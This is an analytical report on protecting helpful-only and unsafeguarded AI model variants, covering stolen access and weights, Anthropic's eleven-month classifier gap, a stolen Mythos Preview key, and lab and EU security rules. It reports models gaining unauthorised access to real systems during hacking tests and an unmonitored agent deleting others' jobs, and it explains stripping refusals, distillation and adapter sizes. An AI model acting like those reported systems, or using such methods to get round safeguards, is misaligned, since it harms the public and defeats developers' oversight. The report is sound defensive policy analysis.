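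A public leak is different, because people must be able to find the model to download it. If somebody had published the weights of a closely guarded frontier model, the developer and many others would very probably have noticed. A thief who passed a copy privately to a small group could escape notice as easily as a state.

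## Can someone get an unsafeguarded model without stealing its weights?

Someone without the means to run a stolen model could still use an unsafeguarded one, without taking its weights, if they could send requests to the developer's servers with the safeguards off. The developer would supply the hardware and pay for the computing, possibly without noticing.

Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a long password sent with every request. The key identifies an account, whose settings determine which models it can use and which classifiers check its traffic. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, so until Anthropic cancelled the key, an intruder with a Mythos 5 partner's key could use the hacking ability that classifiers block for Fable 5 customers.

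Someone could reach an unsafeguarded model by using another person's credentials, or through a legitimate account that the developer had misconfigured. Both happened at Anthropic between May 2025 and April 2026.

The intruder's access depends on which model the account can use and which safeguards are still on. With a key to a helpful-only test model, the intruder can get the same answers as from a stolen copy of that model. If the developer has only switched off the classifiers, the model still has its trained refusals, and the intruder can get around them only with jailbreaks. Some test set-ups, like OpenAI's in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, fall between these two cases.

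### Stolen access compared with stolen weights

| | Stolen access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The developer's | The thief must own or rent it |
| Ending it | The developer cancels the key or corrects the setting | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Records | The developer can log every request | The developer sees nothing |
| Amount of use | The developer can cap it | Only the thief's hardware limits it |
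| Refusals | The intruder must get round them with jailbreaks | The thief can remove them |
| What the thief keeps | The answers, and perhaps a model trained on them | The whole model |

Developers can cancel access quickly and selectively, even for large organisations. In June 2026 a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version. Later that month Anthropic got government approval to restore some access to Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026). If those organisations had held the weights, enforcing the order would have depended on each of them deleting its copy.

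Records are useful only if somebody reads them in time. Customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If an investigator learned of an intrusion two months after it began, the developer might already have deleted the early traffic, unless a monitoring system had flagged it.

The developer can't take back answers the model has already given. Someone seeking a single piece of working attack code might need only an afternoon of access. Intruders could also train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The new model would usually be weaker than the original, but they could keep it permanently and it would have none of the original's classifiers.

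Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The report includes only abuse that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how common attempts are.

A usage cap can greatly reduce the amount of text someone can collect for distillation. If a hosted model writes 50 tokens a second, one continuous stream produces about 60 million tokens in two weeks. Five streams produce about 300 million, roughly as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach a model the biology that had been filtered out of its training data. If the developer limited the API key to 100,000 tokens a day, which is plenty for one person asking questions, two weeks would yield 1.4 million. The cap would not stop someone who needed only a few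 good answers.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The largest known lapse of this kind became public on August 14, 2026, in Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026). It involved the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account.

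In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic says many vendors' screening could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the policy's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, so the phrase refers to attackers with fairly modest skills and resources. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of the vendors before April 2026.

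The cause was that the contractors' traffic carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything or recording what they would have blocked, and nothing reached the systems that review suspicious traffic. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but nobody had a reason to search them. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, a stream of warnings from the feedback platforms might have exposed the mistake within days.

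The contractors' models would still have refused some requests, though how many is uncertain because people who rate answers for training may work with a model before its refusal training is complete.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the eleven months for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful work). Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

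The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the 378 from red-teaming. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, so an attacker hired as one would have looked like any other red-teamer, and Anthropic named that job as the likely way for an attacker to get access. Staff read only 30 of these transcripts. Finding no problems in a random 30 is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with up to about 35 of the 378 being a problem. The first pass also relied on Sonnet 5 to notice harmful content, and it may have missed someone who split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions.

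Despite the clean result, Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk in February from very low to low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the likelihood of similar mistakes is the right thing to worry about. He suggests that when someone claims to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they have found a route the classifiers do not cover, rather than a jailbreak.

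Mowshowitz describes another example from the August report. An Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an open-ended task to an agent (a model that works by itself) on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agents it started ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic's later review of transcripts still does not cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

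### The stolen key to Mythos Preview

The second case also involved the feedback vendors, but this time people deliberately exceeded their authorised access. Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work.

The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking by biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not take any weights, see customer data or get into the company's core networks. After checking the logs, Anthropic considers the risk low. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone used the key for biological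 weapons and thinks distillation would be a much greater worry.

Anthropic revoked access 90 minutes after an outside tip. That delay added less than half a percent to the two weeks of exposure, nearly all of which came from the time it took to find out. With the feedback platforms, discovery took eleven months, long enough for a newer release to replace a frontier model.

This may be the same case that Bloomberg reported on April 22. According to PYMNTS's summary of that story, *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026), a source said that a small number of users in a private online forum got into Mythos just as Anthropic was announcing plans to release it to selected companies. The source said the users had kept using it since, though not for cybersecurity, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

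Bloomberg's story and the Risk Report appear to describe the same incident. The story came 15 days after Anthropic announced the programme on April 7, which matches the two weeks in the Risk Report. Both accounts involve the same model, a tip in the same month, and a few people who had no permission. They describe the people differently, but contractors could easily belong to a private forum or share a key with one. The link is still an inference, and neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz mentions Bloomberg's story when discussing the Risk Report. If the cases are separate, two groups reached Anthropic's most restricted model in the same few weeks.

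### Who gets unsafeguarded access with permission

Apart from these lapses, developers also grant access on purpose to people ranging from government scientists to security engineers, and they turn off different safeguards for each group.

| Who | Examples | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, for testing |
| Evaluation organisations | SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, for testing |
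| Vetted security professionals | Project Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, for defensive work |
| | Higher tier of OpenAI's cyber programme | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which seldom refuses |
| Specialists in the developer's own studies | Biologists and virologists in the Mythos Preview tests | A helpful-only model |

Anthropic also names the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among its outside evaluators, but this doesn't mean that either had a model with its safeguards off. Much of METR's testing is of general abilities, and classifiers would seldom block those tests.

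Some of the companies with access are very large. National Law Review's *For Those About to Agentic, We Salute You!* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among those that joined Anthropic in Project Glasswing. Each may have many employees and automated systems using its access, so the number of partners is a poor guide to the number of people who could misuse or lose a credential.

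Developers also keep models that no customer can use. Anthropic does not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that the August Risk Report describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An outsider could reach it only through an employee's account or the company's internal systems. Mowshowitz says Anthropic first deployed it in the parts of the company with better controls.

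### What Anthropic asks of its partners

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards, in an outside evaluator's test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection but did. Five days later, AISI reported that Mythos 5, also without cyber safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

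Anthropic found its three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered whether it could affirm that there were no others.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what followed. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and has resumed them with a set of practices that it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to:

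- Tests run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which by default has no internet access and can connect only to the model itself. The partner keeps the API keys outside it and checks the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The partner also confirms that the task has a solution, since models tend to look for ways round an impossible one.
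- Each prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, while "you do not have internet access" is a claim that may turn out to be false, as it did in July.
- A monitor that knows the permitted scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, ends any run that goes outside the scope and alerts a person.

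If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to judge whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that strays. The rules cover partners who run cyber tests with their own software, not customers of safeguarded models such as Fable 5. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally.

Nearly all of these practices are designed to keep a model from escaping, and they would do much less to stop a person from gaining access. Keeping keys outside the sandbox prevents a model from finding them and also makes them a little harder to steal. The monitor would detect a model attacking the wrong target in an evaluation, but a thief with the partner's key could use it from his own computer, where the partner's monitor does not run. The published practices include no limit on how many of a partner's staff may use a key, no expiry date for keys and no vetting of individuals.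 Private contracts may cover some of these points.

Glasswing partners do not yet have an equivalent. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was still developing companion practices for organisations that use Mythos 5 for ordinary work, not only in short tests. It was also building internal controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its rules require. These would address mistakes like the one with the old instructions.

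### Whether more outsiders should have access

The July incidents are an argument for giving fewer people unsafeguarded models, since an outside organisation's mistake connected the models to the internet. But Anthropic says it had relied largely on that one layer of protection and had mostly reviewed only samples of transcripts after the fact. Its own staff therefore missed the problem too. They also missed the gap on the feedback platforms for eleven months, and learned of the stolen key only from a tip.

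Outsiders have been good at finding jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Mowshowitz reads the Risk Report as showing that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's methods combined. A METR staff member who tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own models found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Testers are most useful before release because, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, developers do not yet know what the model can do.

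But each additional organisation with access adds some chance of a leak. Suppose each outside organisation has a 2 percent chance per year of losing a working credential, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss in a year is about 10 percent with five organisations and about 40 percent with 25. If each loss goes unnoticed for two weeks, the expected exposure rises from 1.4 to 7 days a year.

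A week a year is not trivial, but it is much less than the exposure on the feedback platforms, where 50,000 people had access without biological classifiers for eleven months. Even if each of the 20 additional organisations let 50 people use the model, that would add only 1,000 people, and their employers would probably have vetted them more carefully than many labelling vendors vetted their workers. Developers who worry about how many people have access would do better to restrict contractors' access before testers'.

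Outside testers don't need to hold the weights either. If they work through the developer's servers, they add accounts that the developer can close, but no new copies of the model. This argument would fail if testers insisted on running the model on their own machines, for example to examine its internal activity without the company watching. It is also weaker for tests that involve long and dangerous answers, because the testers then store those answers on their own computers.

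Developers can reduce the risk further, without denying anyone access, by narrowing the terms of that access. A team testing a model's hacking skill does not need the biological classifiers turned off, and a key for a three-week evaluation can expire after three weeks. Turning off blocking should not also turn off logging, since testers need the model to answer but rarely need their use to go unrecorded. A government institute testing classified scenarios may be an exception to the logging rule.

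For now, the company decides who gets access. According to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time it had done so for one of its models. That meant one fewer organisation that could lose its credentials, but AISI also had the best record of finding new jailbreaks.

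## Do these variants change what a developer must protect?

The developer of a closed model already has to keep thieves away from the released weights. A short argument, which starts from Sella Nevo's view that refusals hardly protect a stolen model, implies that helpful-only versions need no extra care:

1. Whoever has the released weights can strip out the refusals.
2. The developer must therefore guard the released weights as if someone had already stripped them.
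3. A helpful-only copy is no more dangerous than a stripped one, so keeping it adds no danger.

The argument is a good guide to how strong a developer's security should be, but a poor guide to what that security should cover.

### Testing the argument

In 2024, RAND backed the claim that a thief can strip a model's safeguards, writing that someone with the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Later experiments mostly support this. Researchers have removed most of the tested refusals from a trillion-parameter open model for under $500. The claim is weaker for unskilled thieves, and it is an extrapolation for the strongest closed models. It does not hold for a released model that never learned the dangerous material.

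The rule that a developer should treat its released weights as already stripped of refusals is sounder. A developer can't choose who steals its model, so it should plan for a thief who knows how to remove refusals, even if many thieves don't. The rule is wrong only when the released model lacks some dangerous knowledge that its unfiltered twin has. A developer that guarded both equally would then spend too much on the filtered model or too little on the unfiltered one.

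A helpful-only copy can add danger even if refusals are easy to remove. The developer in the earlier example has 20 serving sites and one test cluster, each with a 1 percent chance of theft per year. The serving sites alone give thieves an 18.2 percent chance of getting the capability in a year, and the helpful-only copy on the test cluster raises that to 19.0 percent. If staff guard the test cluster less carefully and its own chance of theft is 5 percent, the total is 22.3 percent. The copy therefore adds 0.8 percentage points if the developer guards it as well as the product, but 4.1 points if the developer relaxes its guard in the belief that the copy adds no danger.

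The helpful-only copy matters more when there are fewer other copies. Anthropic doesn't plan to release its internal Model 2, so no customer-facing servers hold the weights, and the theft risk comes entirely from the copies its staff use for research and testing.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument's comparison of one stolen file with another leaves out that a helpful-only version is usually an additional file, stored in a different place and handled by different people. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.6. If each was a full set of weights, each was another copy to steal, and evaluation staff who didn't need access to the product's servers may have had access to it.

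It also assumes a skilled thief, but a model that already lacks safeguards is most valuable to lone insiders and terrorist groups who could not remove them from a very large model themselves.

Some variants can also do things that the released model can't, either because they are unfiltered versions of a filtered model or because they received extra training. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, contrasts two OpenAI models for vetted security professionals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to have more hacking ability than GPT-5.4. Three weeks later it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it trained mainly to refuse less and did not intend to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Stealing GPT-5.4-Cyber would therefore give a thief more hacking ability than the standard model has, while stealing GPT-5.5-Cyber would mostly give them a model that refuses less.

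The argument's largest omission is access. It covers only weights, so it can't justify leaving the settings that switch off safeguards unprotected. Anthropic let contractors use a model without its biological classifiers for eleven months, and a developer could do the same even if it protected every weights file perfectly.

Separate treatment has drawbacks, however. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened security in its research environments after the Hugging Face breach. A significant number of tasks involving its Astra model were still on hold in mid-August while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored. These measures cover much more than helpful-only models, but they show that strict handling can delay research.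 Much of the burden of special rules for helpful-only models would fall on safety testers, who use these models most.

A developer could also make matters worse by taking security staff away from its serving sites. In the example, if this cut the test cluster's risk to zero but raised each serving site's risk from 1 to 1.1 percent, the yearly chance of losing the capability would rise from 19.0 to 19.8 percent. If the released model's safeguards are easy to strip, protecting that model comes first, and any special protection for the variants has to be additional.

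### What OpenAI's frameworks require

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023), its policy for matching precautions to what its models can do, rated each model's risk before and after mitigations in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The post-mitigation rating determined whether OpenAI could release the model, while the pre-mitigation rating was "meant to guide the level of our security efforts". Testers were to determine the pre-mitigation rating using base models and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no mitigations.

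If a model reached "high" pre-mitigation risk, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its security so that nobody could bypass its mitigations by stealing the model. Suggested steps included limiting access to named people, requiring strict approval and running the model only in restricted environments. Because the requirement depended on pre-mitigation risk, even a model that refused every dangerous request would have needed this protection. OpenAI was in effect treating its weights as if their mitigations had already been removed, but it did not say how to guard the fine-tuned versions it would make for testing.

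The first version also counted removing dangerous material from the training data as a mitigation. Read literally, this would base the security of a filtered model on the abilities of an unfiltered one. A thief could not get those abilities by removing the safeguards from the filtered weights, so this would be more protection than those weights need, though about the right amount for the unfiltered ones.

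The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no pre- and post-mitigation ratings. Security controls now depend on whether a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it measures this on a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which "may require a separate model variant". The effect is much the same as in 2023, because teaching a model to refuse still doesn't lower the security it needs.

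OpenAI did not add a security rule for the separate variant. Its controls for High models include limiting each employee's access to what the job requires, layered defences and regular outside audits. A helpful-only version of a High model presumably needs these controls too, because it is at least as capable. But the framework's examples of deployments that trigger tests and reports are new models for release, significant internal agents, changed conditions for an existing model, and updates or smaller copies with unexpectedly large gains. A version built only for testing does not clearly fit any of these. An internal advisory group decides ambiguous cases.

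OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer. The company wrote it to meet legal requirements, including California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. When publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework has one set of controls for "unreleased model weights", with encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. Another set covers access through an interface, which OpenAI limits to authorised staff, reviews regularly, monitors and caps.

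"Unreleased" weights could be those of models that aren't yet products, or any that OpenAI hasn't published, including GPT-5.6's. Either reading covers a helpful-only version, but only in the same way as any other unreleased weights. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between staff who use a model with its safeguards on and staff who use it with them off.

OpenAI did single out one kind of variant after the July breach. In August it applied its strictest security to all cyber-related work, including "cyber models", and to work involving Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A less capable cyber model would therefore get the same protection as Astra because of its purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, separate from internal and external use, in which the company trains and tests models on clusters cut off from the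 internet. OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain the models, but they would also obstruct a human thief, who needs a way to get the model file out.

### What Anthropic and other companies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends guarding against the misuse of "stolen or modified" weights but has no category for helpful-only models. Such a category would fit easily into the older plan on Anthropic's policy page, from October 2024. That plan describes several clearance levels for employees and compartments that depend on the type of asset, so that a single break-in exposes less. Nobody would have standing access to the weights, and an employee who needed them would give a reason, get a colleague's approval and receive temporary permission. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights to expose intruders. The plan was non-binding, and its list of controls does not say what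 the asset types are.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was applying to its more dangerous models. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. This may have honestly reflected what the company could defend against. But insiders are the thieves most able to choose the helpful-only copy over the released one, so the standard gave the least protection against the thefts in which the choice of copy matters most.

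*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Google DeepMind's framework, then in version 3.0, defines "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". By that definition, a model's refusals should not keep it below a threshold, but the definition does not specify how to protect a version without refusals.

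All of the 12 policies except Naver's cover the security of weights, but only seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities when testing it. Magic, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA promise to protect weights but don't make this testing commitment, so they could base their precautions on tests of a model that was refusing or holding back. Microsoft does make it, but its lowest risk level for weapons covers a model that "does not respond" to questions about attacks. Unless Microsoft's testers remove the refusals first, they could rate a dangerous model as low risk because it reliably refuses.

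OpenAI and Anthropic both base their precautions on what a model could do without refusals, and neither names the helpful-only version as a separate asset.

### Proposals to grade what a laboratory holds

RAND's 2024 report also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a system can probably stop. SL3 should stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first standard for SL5, at which a system could plausibly withstand those agencies' highest-priority operations. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are taking part in the wider project, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and national security officials.

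The project defines five levels of sensitivity, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with stricter vetting of staff at each step. Its critical assets include models that pass the company's chosen capability thresholds, research and software that would help a rival build similar models, the data that goes into models, and the text they produce, because rivals can train their own models on it. A helpful-only model would qualify for the same protection as the released one, since both pass the same thresholds. The sensitivity levels could still treat the two differently by limiting who may work with the version that has no refusals. Because outputs count as assets, so do the records of dangerous-capability tests, which contain answers the released model would not have given.

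*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies start with the models they use internally, an approach it calls "differential security". Companies would identify every internal model that poses more risk than their best public one and protect it against at least OC4 attackers, RAND's category for leading state-sponsored groups. The essay estimates that companies are now at about SL3, one level short of that protection.

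The essay's list of internal models includes helpful-only versions, models built for the company's own work, model organisms (models researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour), permissive models for vetted users, and versions trained to be as dangerous as possible. An automated process would decide which of them need full testing. According to the essay, some never get any because the company made them for a small research project and never meant to release them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic appears to have grouped variants of Opus 4.6 under that model's name instead of listing them separately.

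Starting with internal models is practical because a company can harden a few research clusters, learn how the rules affect its staff's work, and then extend them. How much this reduces risk depends on the released model. In the example of 20 serving sites, making the test cluster perfectly secure lowers the yearly risk by only 0.8 points if the released model's safeguards are easy to strip. If the released model lacks the dangerous knowledge, the same step eliminates the entire remaining risk of 1 percent. The case for starting with internal models is therefore strongest when they are more capable than the public ones, and weaker for a helpful-only copy of a model already on sale.

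### What needs protecting

Taken together, the variants leave a developer with more to guard than weights files:

| Asset | What a thief gains | What else he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete helpful-only weights | A model ready to use | Hardware |
| Difference file that removes refusals | The developer's own stripping, already tested | The matching main weights, hardware |
| Removable part of a model with deleted knowledge | The missing knowledge | The reduced model, hardware |
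| Version trained to be as dangerous as possible | Willingness and perhaps extra skill | Hardware, and the main weights if it is a difference file |
| Training data for that version | Expert material | Any capable model, including an open one |
| Settings and credentials | Use of an unguarded model | Nothing, until the developer notices |
| Records of dangerous-capability tests | Dangerous answers, already written | The ability to carry them out |

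The training data is easy to overlook. It can be small, and it can be used to train models other than the one it was written for. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their simulated attack would take up a little over a gigabyte as plain text. A thief who stole a developer's collection of expert examples could train an open-weight model on it without accessing the developer's weights. The essay's author also suggests adding training data and proprietary algorithms to the inventory.

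### How small a difference file can be

Engineers often fine-tune a large model without changing its main weights. They train a small add-on, called an adapter, which the computer combines with the main weights when the model runs. LoRA, the method that Lermen and his co-authors used on Llama 2, works this way. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and for each matrix *W* that the engineers want to change, they train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and add their product:

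$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67.1 million numbers. If the adapter's rank (the width of the thin matrices) is 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the original.

At the same ratio, an adapter for a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would have about 11 billion parameters and take up 22 gigabytes at two bytes each. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, about 70 times as much. This estimate is rough because K3's matrices are not all square, and engineers can choose a different rank or adapt only some layers.

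The difference in size matters because a developer can limit how fast data leaves its network, as Anthropic does, according to the essay. If copying the main weights under such a limit took 100 days, copying the adapter would take less than a day and a half. The adapter is useless without the main weights, but a thief who got those by a slower route, or an insider who already had them, would need only the adapter.

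Whether the small file is worth stealing depends on whether a thief could recreate it from the main weights. Abliteration can require only a single refusal direction, which for this model would be a list of 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. Anyone who has the main weights can work out that direction, so a thief gains little by taking it. The main weights alone would not let a thief recreate an adapter that holds the results of expensive expert training, or the part deleted from a model built with a method like selective gradient masking, so those files are more worth stealing.

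A developer could keep the small file away from the main weights, so that a thief would have to steal both to get the variant. This protects the variant in storage, but testers must load both files onto the same machines to run it. AI companies have not published how they store their variants.

### Keeping fewer of them

A developer can also reduce what it has to protect by building a helpful-only version when a test needs it and deleting it afterward. If removing refusals takes few resources, the developer can do it again and has little reason to store the result. If it takes many, the stored copy deserves extra protection. Either way, the developer should not keep a poorly guarded copy for convenience.

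Building a variant on demand has drawbacks. Versions made by the same method can differ, and the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, so testers would have to check each new build before trusting its scores. They may also need the exact version they tested before, to repeat a result or compare it with a newer model. The developer would still have to store the recipe and the training examples. Whoever builds the variant also needs permission to alter the main weights, which is more dangerous to grant than permission to query a finished model.

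Deleting a variant after testing has fewer drawbacks, provided that staff find every copy, including backups and copies made for speed on particular machines. OpenAI chose a middle option for the prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach by deactivating and encrypting it. The company can still return to an encrypted copy, which is nearly as safe as no copy if very few people can get the key.

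The number of people who can take the weights may matter more than the number of files. In Nevo's example, a company is 98 percent sure that each of 50 people won't leak, which implies a 64 percent chance of at least one leak. With 10 people, the chance would be 18 percent. If the system releases the weights only when two people approve, a leak requires at least two people willing to take part. The chance that a group includes two such people is 26 percent with 50 people and 1.6 percent with 10. These two-person figures may be too high because they assume that disloyal colleagues would find each other, or too low because they leave out a careless approver who signs whatever a colleague asks for.

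Most testers don't need to be among the ten, since they can work through the developer's servers. The staff who can switch off classifiers for an account do belong among them, because any of them could give someone access to an unguarded model without opening a weights file.

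## For how long must these variants be protected?

A helpful-only model needs protection for as long as stealing it would give someone an ability they could not easily get elsewhere. Three events can end that period:

- The developer securely deletes the variant, so there is nothing left to steal.
- The released model it came from becomes public, because the developer publishes the weights or somebody leaks them. Anyone with the hardware can then strip the public copy.
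- A model that anyone can download matches the variant's dangerous abilities.

Retiring the product does not end it. Customers lose access to the model, but the developer usually still has the weights.

### The rule in the EU's Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how companies that offer these models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the safety and security of the most advanced models, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires companies that sign to protect a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted" (Commitment 6). A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

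The rule does not require the developer to be the one who publishes, so a leak of the weights to a public website would presumably end the duty too. The duty would continue after a theft if the weights stayed private.

The rule applies to helpful-only versions because the glossary's definition of "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. Evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists", and the developer must take account of the resulting security risk. The Code also requires a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, which would help a developer find every copy of a variant when deleting it.

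The Code does not have the force of law. The European Commission calls it a "voluntary tool" in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and has confirmed with the AI Board that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

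Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of having met the Act's obligations, so a company that stopped guarding a variant because it thought the exemption applied could still be in breach. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, were to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

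### Two cases the wording leaves open

A developer may publish a safety-trained model but keep a version that it fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI made two such versions of gpt-oss-120b and did not release them. If "the model" in Commitment 6 means only the published version, the developer's duty ends once that version's weights are public. The glossary's broader definition suggests that the duty continues, because the weights of the fine-tuned version are neither public nor deleted.

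The exemption would not help the developer at first, because the glossary treats each version as a separate model for this comparison, and the fine-tuned version is not inferior to the published one it came from. The developer would have to protect the fine-tuned version until a stronger downloadable model appeared.

I think that is the right result for a version with extra dangerous training, but it is too strict for an ordinary helpful-only copy of a published model. That copy's weights are not public either, and a copy with the same abilities as the published model isn't inferior to it. Read literally, the Code would require the developer to keep guarding a file that outsiders could roughly recreate from the published weights for a few hundred dollars, though the developer could delete the file instead.

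The other case is a variant that is weaker overall than a downloadable model but stronger in one dangerous field, such as an older model with special training in hacking. Samwald and colleagues do not specify whether a model must be inferior on average or in every field. Another rule in the chapter, which lets a developer treat a new model as no riskier than an older one, is more precise. It requires the new model to score no higher on any relevant test, apart from negligible differences, and the developer to compare the models separately for each kind of risk. A company could argue that Samwald and colleagues left these requirements out of Commitment 6 on purpose.

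However, the Code also asks signatories to interpret its commitments in light of their aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A model that is better at designing pathogens than any downloadable model creates that risk whatever its average score. Comparing the models field by field is therefore the better reading, though it can be overcautious. If one downloadable model overtook the variant in biology and another did so in hacking, the variant would not be inferior to either one alone, so the exemption would not apply, even though a thief could download both.

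### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on a general index that combines many tests. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's studies, also includes an estimate of about three months from October 2025 and a study of cyber ability alone from October 16, 2026. In the cyber study, the strongest open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

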